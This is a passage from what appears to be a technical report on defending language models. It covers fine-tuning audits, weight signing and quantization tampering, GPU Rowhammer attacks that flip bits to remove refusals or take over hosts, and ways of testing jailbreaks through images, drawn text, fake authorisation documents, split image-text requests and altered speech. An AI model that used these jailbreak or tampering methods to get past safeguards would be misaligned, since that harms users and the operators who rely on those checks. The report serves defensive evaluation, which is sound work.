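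where KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The result is zero if the models make identical predictions and grows as they move apart. Since honest fine-tuning changes predictions too, the method then compares full answers on the tasks that changed most. It worked on more than 200 models with few false alarms. But it looks for biased content planted in a particular task, not for lost refusals, and the affected task must be on the auditor's list.

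### How many honest customers an audit would flag

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still affect many customers, because attackers are probably rare. If a fraction $a$ of jobs come from attackers, and an audit detects a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest jobs, then the number of honest jobs flagged for each attack caught is

$$\frac{f\,(1 - a)}{d\,a}$$

In a hypothetical service, each of 10,000 customers submits one job and 10 of them are attackers. With the full set of tools, $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, so the audit would catch between five and six attackers and flag about 100 honest customers, or roughly 18 for each attacker caught. That ratio would fall to about 1.8 if 1% of customers were attackers. It would rise to about 89 if attackers stayed at 0.1% but the true false-alarm rate were 5%.

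A provider therefore shouldn't close an account because of one flag. It could hold the tuned model back and have a person review the evidence, which is manageable for 100 jobs. But if attackers can simply resubmit, a detection rate of 56.2% offers limited protection. Assuming that each audit is independent, an attacker who tries three times has a chance of

$$1 - 0.562^3 \approx 82\%$$

of getting through at least once. The provider should link repeated submissions and treat a second flag on the same account as much stronger evidence than the first.

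A provider can also measure false alarms on its own past jobs. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, it would need to run about 3,000 independent audits of jobs known to be honest without a false alarm. Even at 0.1%, under the original assumption, an auditor that detected half the attacks would flag about two honest customers for each attacker it caught.

### Accidental damage by honest customers

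Some of these false alarms may point to real problems. One of the benign models that Egler and colleagues tested was fine-tuned on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. It then refused harmful requests less reliably, though its answers weren't especially useful or coherent. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites research in which unusual but harmless training examples weakened safety about as much as deliberate attacks did.

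The provider or customer needs to compare the tuned model with the original on the same harmful requests, because this problem arises without bad intent and screening for intent won't find it. The test should count the requests that the original refused but the tuned model answers, and score how useful the harmful answers are. It should also include harmless requests, to check whether a repair has made the model refuse too much.

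The tests should match how the customer will use the model, including the language, typical tasks and system message (the standing instruction placed before each conversation). Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message in deployment as in training, because the model may otherwise perform worse. Testing without that message could miss a failure that every user would encounter. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests even when a model has passed the company's 13 checks.

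If refusals have weakened, the customer can try an earlier copy of the model, add safety examples or train for less time, and then repeat the tests. If a customer fine-tunes a model that has already been fine-tuned, each new version should be compared with the original model on the same tests, because comparing it only with the previous version could hide small losses in safety that add up.

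## Protecting stored and running weights from alteration

A provider that audits every fine-tuning job can still serve altered weights if somebody changes the files on their way to the server or the numbers in its memory. This section covers outsiders who change a copy that somebody else relies on, rather than people who lawfully hold a copy and are free to change it. Weights typically go from the publisher to a download site, through a conversion that makes them smaller, and then from storage into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). A check at one stage can't detect a change made at a later one, so each stage needs its own check.

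### What a signature proves

Most download sites let anyone publish a model, even under a name similar to a well-known model's. A user should therefore first find out which account belongs to the developer.

A signature then ties the files to that developer. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. A plain hash posted next to the download protects less, because an attacker who controls the site can replace both the file and the hash.

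Common tools for signing models are recent. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a tool that works with models of any format and size. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, which lets signers prove their identity through an online login instead of managing keys for years, and records each signature in a log.

A valid signature shows only that the files haven't changed since the key holder signed them. It is just as valid if the publisher trained on poisoned data or an intruder changed the weights before signing, so a signed model still needs the same behaviour tests as an unsigned one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current checks concentrate on the finished model and neglect the software that built it.

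A signature also protects only the files it covers. A deployed model comes with settings and a template that formats each conversation for the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing the weights alone let an attacker change these other files, whereas signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use stopped the attack. NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue this way, so users verify the weights, settings and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) together.

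Adapters leave a similar gap. An adapter is a small file of extra weights, such as the two thin matrices in low-rank fine-tuning, that a server adds to a finished model. Trend Micro's *This Is How Your LLM Gets Compromised* explains that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the original file's hash. The list of approved files should therefore cover adapters, and the server should refuse to load any adapter that isn't listed.

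Older file formats for model weights, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as somebody opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this, which protects the computer, but they don't stop someone from altering the weights stored in the file.

### Conversion to lower precision

Publishers usually release weights with 16 bits each, but many people run versions with about four bits per weight. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this cuts the file from 140 GB to roughly 35 GB, plus some scaling factors. The conversion rewrites almost the whole file, so the publisher's signature no longer matches it. Whoever converted the file, usually a third party, can sign the new version, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether they converted the original faithfully.

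The direct way to check a converted model is to repeat the conversion and compare the results bit for bit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of converted models in one popular format. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, because they all left out the software environment. The environment matters because processors and compilers round intermediate results slightly differently, which can change the scaling factors.

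The problem is mostly poor record-keeping. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they added two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

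An approximate match is much weaker evidence. Liu and Tsai estimate that ordinary rounding differences could hide scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 140 million weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. Their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted edit.

Published research, including *Mind the Gap*, which Liu and Tsai cite, has also shown that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after conversion. Repeating the conversion without tampering would still reproduce it. An organisation should therefore run its safety tests on the converted file it will deploy, even if it did the conversion itself.

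### Checking weights as a server loads them

Many services download the weights again each time a new server starts. Kliukovkin (2026) shows in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* why the usual security checks can miss a swapped file. Those checks run before the server starts and downloads the weights, and they inspect only the model's address. If an intruder has replaced the file at that address, the server loads the replacement.

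Kliukovkin proposes that the program that downloads the weights should also check them. The operator can specify the expected hash in advance, require a signature from an approved publisher, or do both, and the server won't start if a check fails. In his tests, computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while computing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

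However, the check happens only once. Another program with access to the same storage could change the files after the check but before the model server reads them. If the server restarts automatically, it may also reload the files without a new check. Giving programs read-only access to the files reduces the first risk, and repeating the check at every restart deals with the second.

### How memory faults change a running model

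GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are packed tightly in rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data that their program has no permission to access. The weight file on disk stays the same, so its hash and signature remain correct.

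A single flip can have a large effect because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. The highest exponent bit counts for 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by

$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

and turns 0.01 into about 655. A flip in the last digit would change the same weight by less than a tenth of one per cent.

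Researchers have often studied such faults by changing chosen bits in a copy of the weights and measuring the result. These simulations show how sensitive a model is to flipped bits, but they let the researcher flip any bit. On real hardware, only certain weak memory cells flip, and the attacker has to get the right part of the victim's model into them.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first bit flips on a separate graphics card. They caused eight in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. A single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models to below 1%.

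Removing a language model's refusals takes more precision, because the model must keep working. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) did this with at most 25 targeted bit flips. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists jailbreaking language models among the attacks that researchers had already carried out with Rowhammer on GPUs.

### Error-correcting memory and how it failed

In response to GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory repair small errors. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA said the Toronto researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". That was true of GPUHammer, which had produced only single flips. Lin and colleagues report that ECC on the A6000 can slow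 a model by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory (3 GB of 48 GB).

Some operators had accepted the risk to avoid that overhead. For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out cards of this type with ECC off by default. With ECC off, the researchers used bit flips to gain full control of the GPU's memory and then of the host computer. Google paid them a $600 reward. heise online's article *GPUBreach* took the small sum as a sign that Google didn't consider the danger very high.

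GPUThor, an attack the same university group disclosed in August 2026, defeated ECC (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The group tested four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At such rates, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same small block of data.

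A simple error-correcting code shows why three bit flips are worse than two. Suppose the memory stores every 0 as 0000 and every 1 as 1111, and corrects errors by choosing the closest valid pattern. The table shows what happens to a stored 0.

| Bits flipped | Pattern read | Closest valid pattern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0000 | The memory restores the correct value |
| 2 | 0011 | 0000 and 1111 are equally close | The memory detects an error but can't repair it |
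| 3 | 0111 | 1111 | The memory "repairs" the data to the wrong value |

In the last case, the memory flips the one bit that was still correct and records a successful repair. NVIDIA's code needs far less extra storage, one byte for every 16 bytes of data, but it has the same weakness. In any code of this kind, some valid patterns are only four flips apart, so three flips can leave the data one flip away from the wrong valid pattern.

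With ECC on, Lin and colleagues attacked four sections of the A6000's memory for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, each of which stopped everything running on it, and one silent three-flip error. They then gained full control of the host computer. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

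The A6000 is the only card on which the paper shows the takeover working with ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported this for all four cards. The other three belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let the researchers turn ECC on. Those cards also produced double flips, so ECC would probably not make them safe. Customers who rent a card should ask whether ECC is on, because they may not be able to change the setting.

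NVIDIA has since changed its advice. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, the company said in an August notice that ECC isn't a complete defence by itself. NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover.

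The IOMMU limits these attacks but does not stop all of them. When Lin and colleagues exploited errors that the A6000 had detected, they could take over the computer only if the IOMMU was off. A silent error let them do so even with the IOMMU on, but they found only one such error in the whole test.

### Taking over a machine and removing refusals

GPUBreach and GPUThor showed that an attacker can take control of a computer, but neither paper tested whether a language model still refused harmful requests. An attacker with that control could replace the weights, but could also read users' conversations, copy a private model or shut the service down. In the GPUBreach tests, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. They also reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero by changing the program code that ran them, without changing any weights.

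An attacker who only wants a model that doesn't refuse has little reason to induce memory faults, because they can edit an open-weight model on their own computer. Memory faults matter more when the target is somebody else's service. For example, a competitor might want to ruin its answers, or an attacker might want it to give its users harmful advice.

The attacker must also be able to run their own program on the same GPU as the model. Ordinary chatbot users can't do this, since they only send prompts. The risk is greatest where several customers rent time on one GPU, or where an organisation runs untrusted code on the GPU that serves its model.

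Researchers have found no bit flips on many other cards. GPUThor produced none on an NVIDIA A30, which has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type found in server GPUs for large models. Lin and colleagues had earlier found none on an A100, which also has HBM. GPUThor also produced none on newer cards with the same GDDR6 memory as the four vulnerable ones. The Next Web says the researchers found none on the newer GDDR7 memory either, but the GPUThor paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested.

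These results don't prove that such memory is safe. On the A6000, a better method raised the rate from GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 within about a year. The GPUThor paper warns that server cards such as the A100 depend on ECC of the same strength, so triple flips would defeat it there too if somebody found a way to cause them.

### Remaining measures and their costs

The most effective measure available now is to stop different customers from sharing a GPU. This prevents one customer from reaching another's memory, but a customer who needs a quarter of a GPU must pay for a whole one. It also doesn't help if the customer's own software is malicious. GPUThor's takeover of the A6000 didn't involve a second customer, so an organisation should keep downloaded code and agents' test environments off the machine that serves its model.

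Monitoring takes few resources. A sudden rise in corrected errors, unexpected resets or a run of retired memory rows may indicate an attack. Lin and colleagues warn that the GPUThor attack can escape such monitoring because the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and silent errors don't cause the card to retire a row. Operators should therefore investigate the first sharp rise in corrected errors instead of waiting for the total to pass some limit.

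An operator can detect altered weights directly by periodically hashing the weights in GPU memory and comparing the result with a value stored on another machine. If the two differ, the operator reloads a verified copy. The operator must compute the stored value from the weights after loading, because software often rearranges them on the way into memory. Each full check reads the whole model, which takes time away from answering users.

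Random sampling takes less computation but is unsuited to rare flips. Liu and Tsai note that the number of samples needed to find $m$ altered pieces among $N$ grows in proportion to $N/m$. If one block in a million has changed, checking a random 1% of the blocks has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking a different 1% each minute, in a fixed order, would find a lasting change within 100 minutes, but users might receive bad answers in the meantime. No check of the weights would detect altered program code like that used in GPUBreach, and an attacker with full control of the machine could falsify the result of the check.

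Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect a program and its data even from the machine's administrators. Kliukovkin reports that one widely used system for serving models can now keep the weights encrypted until they are inside such hardware. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran and the data it ran on, which gives customers evidence that the provider loaded the right model. The operator needs suitable processors and has to encrypt each model and manage the keys.

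Encryption and a signed statement at start-up don't by themselves reveal a bit that flips later. Protecting against such flips requires memory with stronger error correction or built-in limits on how often a program can access a row before the memory refreshes the neighbouring rows. These changes require new hardware, and OSG notes that a driver update alone can't fully fix the cards already in use.

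## Testing whether safeguards hold for images, audio and video

A model with unaltered weights may still give a harmful answer when the request arrives as a photograph or a recording. To find such failures, a tester sends the model the same harmful requests in every form the product accepts and compares the answers.

### Setting up the test

The tester starts by listing the forms of input the system accepts, which depend on the product as well as the model. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's inputs. A voice assistant built on such a model would also accept speech, and the tester would need to know how the sound is processed. If a separate program transcribes the speech first, the model never receives the speaker's accent or tone, and a text filter can check the transcript. Other models take in the sound directly.

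Each harmful request then needs a typed version and a version in every other form on the list, all with the same meaning. Suppose there are $n$ requests. Let $b$ be the number that the model refuses when typed but answers when drawn in an image, and let $c$ be the number that it answers when typed but refuses when drawn. Moving from typed to drawn text changes the attack success rate by

$$\frac{b - c}{n}$$

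With 200 requests, $b = 25$ and $c = 5$, the rate rises by 10 percentage points. If $c$ were also 25, the rate wouldn't change, but the tester should still look at the 25 newly answered requests, because the model refused them in one form but answered them in another.

Public benchmarks can supply the requests. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 of them in 13 scenarios, according to Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Its images contain either written words or pictures from an image generator, as *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) explains. A newer benchmark separates the possible causes of a failure more carefully. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, combined 272 harmful requests with six styles of wording, five kinds of picture, and either typed or drawn instructions, which gives

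$$272 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 16{,}320$$

test items. By comparing items that differ in only one respect, they could tell whether the picture or the wording had weakened a refusal. The 16,320 items are weaker evidence than their number suggests, since they repeat the same 272 requests, and only 17 of those concern sexual content.

The tester must also specify what the attacker can do, including whether they have the weights and how many queries they may send. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) includes a test in which the attacker has the weights but doesn't know how the operator alters images before they reach the model. That assumption would suit a company that runs a public model with its own image processing.

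Small differences in attack success rates need careful interpretation because the rates can vary even when the test is unchanged. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* found slight variation between runs caused by rounding on graphics processors, so it compared each altered run with an unaltered one from the same batch.

### Grading answers and counting needless refusals

Grading is harder for images than for text because a model may misread the request. In MMJailBench, GPT-5 scores each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as a successful attack. It also marks answers that show the model misunderstood the request. This allows a second measure,

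$$\text{conditional success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{misread}}}$$

which leaves out the misread requests. Suppose a weak model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 drawn requests and misreads another 40. Its attack success rate is 20%, but it answered a third of the requests it understood, so better eyesight alone could make it more dangerous. A crude grader that treats every answer without a refusal as unsafe might count the 40 misreadings too and report 60%.

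Attackers can also target the grader. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied multi-modal models that rate the quality or safety of pictures. They found that changes too small for people to notice could inflate the ratings, so an unsafe picture could pass as safe. These models rated pictures rather than a chatbot's answers, but a grader that is given the attacker's picture while judging an answer may have the same weakness.

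As a simple precaution, testers can show the grader the typed version of the request and the model's answer, without the picture. Where the harm depends on the picture, a person can write down what the picture and text mean together. Human raters should still check a sample of the grades.

A test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. These should include questions that sound dangerous but aren't. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on protecting audio models, used a spoken version of XSTest, a set of such questions. It also trained its defence on two jailbreak benchmarks and tested it on a third, which shows whether the defence has learned more than the style of its training examples.

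Counting needless refusals can change which system looks best. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models that accept speech. Adding a cautious system message cut the attacks' average success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but it also raised the share of harmless spoken requests refused from 17.1% to 46.1%, which would be too high for most voice assistants.

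### Perturbed images since 2023

An attacker with a model's weights can adjust every pixel of an image to push the model towards the output they want. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that this made image attacks far more successful than automated text attacks. The better of two text attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, succeeded about 8% of the time. Perturbed images succeeded every time against three families of open models that accept images, two of them built on Vicuna.

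The success criterion was lenient, since the model only had to produce a chosen toxic phrase. A perfect score therefore showed that an image could control the model's output, but not that the model would give competent help with something dangerous.

Carlini and colleagues also asked whether the text attacks had failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak. They built test cases for an older model, GPT-2, in which they had already found a successful text by trying huge numbers of possibilities. The better attack solved only 11% of these cases, or 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The attacks' failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that the model was safe, and the researchers predicted that stronger text attacks would succeed.

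Zou and colleagues proved them right later in 2023 by using open models to find text strings that also jailbroke ChatGPT and Claude (recounted in Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*). Text attacks have improved a great deal since, so defenders can no longer treat images as the only serious way past a model's refusals.

Open models without special protection remain vulnerable to perturbed images. Malik and colleagues report that strong perturbations reduced such models' performance to near zero on tasks like describing a picture or answering questions about it. Their main experiments used models built like the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and assumed an attacker with full access to the weights. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work on a private model.

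### Whether an image built on one model works on another

The danger that perturbed images pose to a hosted model depends mostly on whether they transfer, meaning that an image prepared on one model also works on another. If they do, an attacker without the weights can prepare an image in private on a public model, and anyone who obtains that image can reuse it. Otherwise, the attacker has to send the provider many trial images, which the provider can notice and limit.

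In the largest early study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models and found that image jailbreaks mostly did not transfer from one model to another. An image always worked on the model they had prepared it for, and one image could defeat eight models at once. But it had little or no effect on models it had not been prepared for, even those with the same image encoder or underlying language model.

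Transfer improved only between near-identical models. In one experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used models that started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image prepared on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. An image prepared on eight close relatives of a model worked almost as well on that model as a direct attack, but it failed on a relative trained in two stages instead of one.

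Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation based on where an attack acts. In their simplest example, a network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and then computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights. A second network computes the same function but rotates the internal vector, so that $\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Changing the input by $\delta$ has the same effect on both networks, because

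$$\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x + \delta) = w \cdot \phi(x + \delta)$$

Adding a vector $d$ directly to the internal vector is different. It shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot d$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Qd)$. If the rotation is random, the vector has $H$ numbers, and the attacker has chosen the best $d$ for the first network, the second shift is on average about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

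times the size of the first. For $H = 4{,}096$ this is about 1.2%, and the shift is as likely to go the wrong way as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is an input all language models share, whereas the vectors from an image act more like a change inside the model. Their experiments fit this account. Jailbreak text transferred between some of the models on which Schaeffer and colleagues' images had failed, and images did transfer when the two models represented them very similarly.

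This account is incomplete because pixels are also a shared input, and attacks that perturb pixels have long transferred between image classifiers. Real models trained on similar data also aren't random rotations of one another, so the 1.2% illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict a success rate.

More recent work has found some transfer to closed models. In February 2026, Cui and colleagues reported that an attack using an image prepared on one open model raised the average rate of harmful answers across three small closed models from 20% to 32%. The models were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all among their makers' cheapest. The attack also changed the accompanying text, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the image from that of the text. Judging by the percentages, each model received only about 50 requests, too few to say much about any one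 of them.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) reports perturbed images that transferred to leading models and changed how those models interpreted them, along with failures in image moderation. This differs from a jailbreak because a model that mistakes one object for another keeps its refusal behaviour. Such attacks may also transfer more easily than jailbreaks, because different encoders learn similar representations of what a picture shows. Such an image could still get forbidden content past a filter or cause a model to give a user a false description of a document. The paper cautions that its success rates don't establish that every other model is equally vulnerable.

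On this evidence, a company that has lightly fine-tuned a public model should expect jailbreak images prepared on the original to work at least partly on its own version. A provider with a private model can expect most jailbreak images from unrelated models to fail, but should still include some in its tests. Publishing several models closely related to a hosted one would make attacks on it easier to prepare.

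### Text drawn in images and pictures that add authority

In MMJailBench, the 16 models gave harmful answers to an average of 40.6% of requests drawn in an image, compared with 50.7% of typed ones. Drawing a request can still get past filters and refusals built for typed text, and it needs no technical skill.

Misreading accounts for little of that gap. The models misunderstood 4.1% of drawn requests and 0.4% of typed ones. Without those cases, the rates are 42.3% and 50.9%, so the gap shrinks only from 10.1 points to 8.6.

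Models vary so much that a provider can't predict from the average how its own model will behave. The rates for typed and drawn requests differed by 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by about 34 points for Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, but by only 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark also doesn't test a product's separate text filter, which a drawn request might pass even if the model is no more willing to answer it.

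Pictures can also weaken refusals without containing any instructions. Wang and colleagues compared the same requests with several kinds of picture and with none.

| Picture sent with the request | Attack success rate | Change from no picture (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | – |
| Nature scene | 35.5% | +0.7 |
| Blank image | 37.0% | +2.2 |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% | +8.5 |
| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 |
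| Authorisation document | 47.7% | +13.0 |

The nature scene and the blank image show that merely attaching a picture makes little difference. The effect depends on the picture's meaning, and was largest for a document that appeared to give permission. The chatbot cannot check whether the document is real.

The models gave harmful answers to 34.8% of the requests without a picture. That is nearly three-quarters of the 47.7% that a study with no text-only comparison might attribute entirely to pictures. The wording of the request mattered more than any picture, with a gap of over 40 percentage points between the most and least effective styles. Many apparent image jailbreaks may therefore be text jailbreaks with an image attached, and testers can find this out only by including a text-only control.

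### Requests split between a picture and text

A user of the publisher's detective-novel chatbot could split a request between image and text by uploading a photograph of the book's cover and typing "Who did it?" The cover is public and the question doesn't identify the book, so a filter that checks the two separately has no reason to block either.

To test for this, the tester needs to send the picture with an innocent question, such as who wrote the book on the cover, then the words with an innocent picture, and then the original pair. The model should answer the first two normally and refuse the third. If it also refuses the first, it has learned to refuse requests containing the picture, regardless of what the picture and words mean together.

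MMJailBench can't measure how often requests split between picture and text succeed, because its instructions contain the whole harmful request and its pictures only add context. MM-SafetyBench comes closer by pairing each question with a related image, but a single success rate for these pairs doesn't show whether the model would have answered the text alone. Cui and colleagues found that six open models gave harmful answers to between 21% and 44% of MM-SafetyBench's requests before any attack. Testers therefore also have to test the picture and the text separately to measure the effect of combining them.

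### Speech and altered sound

Recordings can get past safeguards through what the speaker says or how the recording sounds. Feng and colleagues tested both with 100 harmful requests, which a speech generator read aloud to the ten open models. The table shows the average success rate with no added defence.

| What changed in the recording | Attempts per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
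| Nothing | 1 | 7.1% |
| Harmless material around the request | 1 | 16.5% |
| Wording taken from text jailbreaks | 1 | 17.6% |
| A story around the request | 1 | 37.6% |
| Sound processing, such as speed or background noise | Up to 20 | 22.3% |
| Way of speaking, such as accent or emotion | Up to 20 | 45.8% |

Changing the voice appears to be the most effective method, but it had up to 20 attempts at each request and counted as a success if any one of them worked. If attempts were independent, a 3% chance of success on each would be enough to produce

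$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{20} \approx 46\%$$

That 3% is less than half the 7.1% success rate of a single plain recording. The calculation shows that a fair comparison would also allow 20 attempts with the plain recording. It doesn't show that accent and emotion have no effect, because it assumes that attempts at the same request are independent. They aren't, since a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others readily.

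Repeated attempts with voice variations were also slower, taking about 75 seconds per request to prepare and send, compared with 12 for the story and just over 3 for a plain recording. Feng and colleagues conclude that the story is the more practical attack and that the voice variations are a better guide to the worst case. A provider should report results for both, since a patient attacker can automate the slower one.

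Audio benchmarks differ in which of these weaknesses they can find. JALMBench mostly converts known text jailbreaks into speech, which tests whether refusals learned from text still apply to spoken requests. AJailBench and Jailbreak-AudioBench also vary properties of the sound itself. A model could do well on spoken versions of text jailbreaks and still respond differently to an unusual voice.

Feng and colleagues tested only artificial speech. They used no microphones, noisy rooms or closed commercial systems, and they didn't test computed perturbations, the audio counterpart of perturbed images. Tests with recordings of real people could also help show whether a model's refusals depend on accent or age. If they do, ordinary users don't all get the same protection, and some may get more needless refusals than others.

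### Video

Video shows events in order, often with sound, so several moments that look harmless separately may convey a harmful meaning together. Researchers have measured very little of this. Only four of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated specifically target video.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two attacks on language models that accept video. One was tested on question answering, where success means a wrong answer about a clip. That is a reason to distrust a model's account of a video from an unknown source, but the test doesn't measure how often video gets a model to answer a harmful request.

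A provider whose product accepts video will therefore have to build much of the test itself. It can reuse the typed requests, putting each one in the pictures, in the soundtrack, or split between the two. It should also check which frames the software passes on, because models often process only a sample of the frames in a clip, and a filter that samples different frames may miss content that reaches the model.

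### Scores for recent models

MMJailBench, published in August 2026, is the broadest external comparison of how well models' safeguards hold for images. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer, across all wordings and pictures, for eight of the 16 models tested.

| Model | All categories | Cyber abuse | Violence and physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
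| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% | 37.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 39.6% | 11.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8% | 53.3% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6% | 55.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.0% | 80.8% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 93.1% | 73.7% |

Every model in the table did worse on cyber abuse than on violence, so a model can score well overall and still be weak in one category. Using a model through its provider's interface did not guarantee safety either. Qwen3-VL-Plus, which the researchers accessed this way, gave harmful answers about three times as often as Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

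GPT-5 ranked first, but it also graded the answers, including its own. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be more convincing if a second grader confirmed it, though grading bias is unlikely to explain its wider lead over GLM-4.6V. The requests were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to refusals would probably do better against all of these models.

Most of the models date from 2025, and the companies have since replaced several of them. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This claim is about requests in general, not specifically about images.

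Scores on OpenAI's older image tests were already close to the maximum. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores from 96.8% to 100% for GPT-5's reasoning version in six categories. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored between 94.6% and 99.5%, and did better than GPT-5 on hateful content. When an older model scores this high, the tests can still detect a serious decline in safety, but they leave little room to show whether a newer model is harder to attack.

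## Defences for image and audio inputs

A provider whose model fails these tests can add protection at several points between the upload and the reply. Software can clean a picture or recording, convert it to text, or screen it with a guard model before the main model receives it. The developer can train the encoder or the whole model to resist attacks better, monitor the model's activations, and check the finished answer. Several of these measures work against only one kind of attack, either perturbed images or requests that a person could read, so the provider needs to know which kind succeeded in its tests.

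### Cleaning the input

An operator can smooth an image, reduce its number of colours or add random noise before the model receives it. A perturbed image relies on many tiny changes that all push the model in the same direction, and random changes can disrupt their combined effect. Jain and colleagues describe a related method called feature squeezing, which compares the model's predictions on the original and simplified images. A large difference suggests that somebody has tampered with the image.

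Malik and colleagues' strongest attack cut the scores of a LLaVA model with an ordinary encoder to almost zero. When they added noise to the images, the scores rose to about the level of models with specially hardened encoders, and accuracy on unattacked images fell only slightly. The noise seems to work by pushing the encoder's output back towards its output for the original image. As the noise got stronger, the similarity between the two outputs rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

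The noise still helped when attackers knew about it and prepared images that worked on average across many noisy copies. It failed against attackers who knew everything about the defence. Adding a written warning about manipulated images to the prompt made little difference to an unprotected model.

Cleaning an image or recording can't remove a request that a person can read or hear. Noise strong enough to hide a handwritten question would also ruin photographs of receipts and forms, and removing background sound from a recording leaves the speaker's words intact.

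### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

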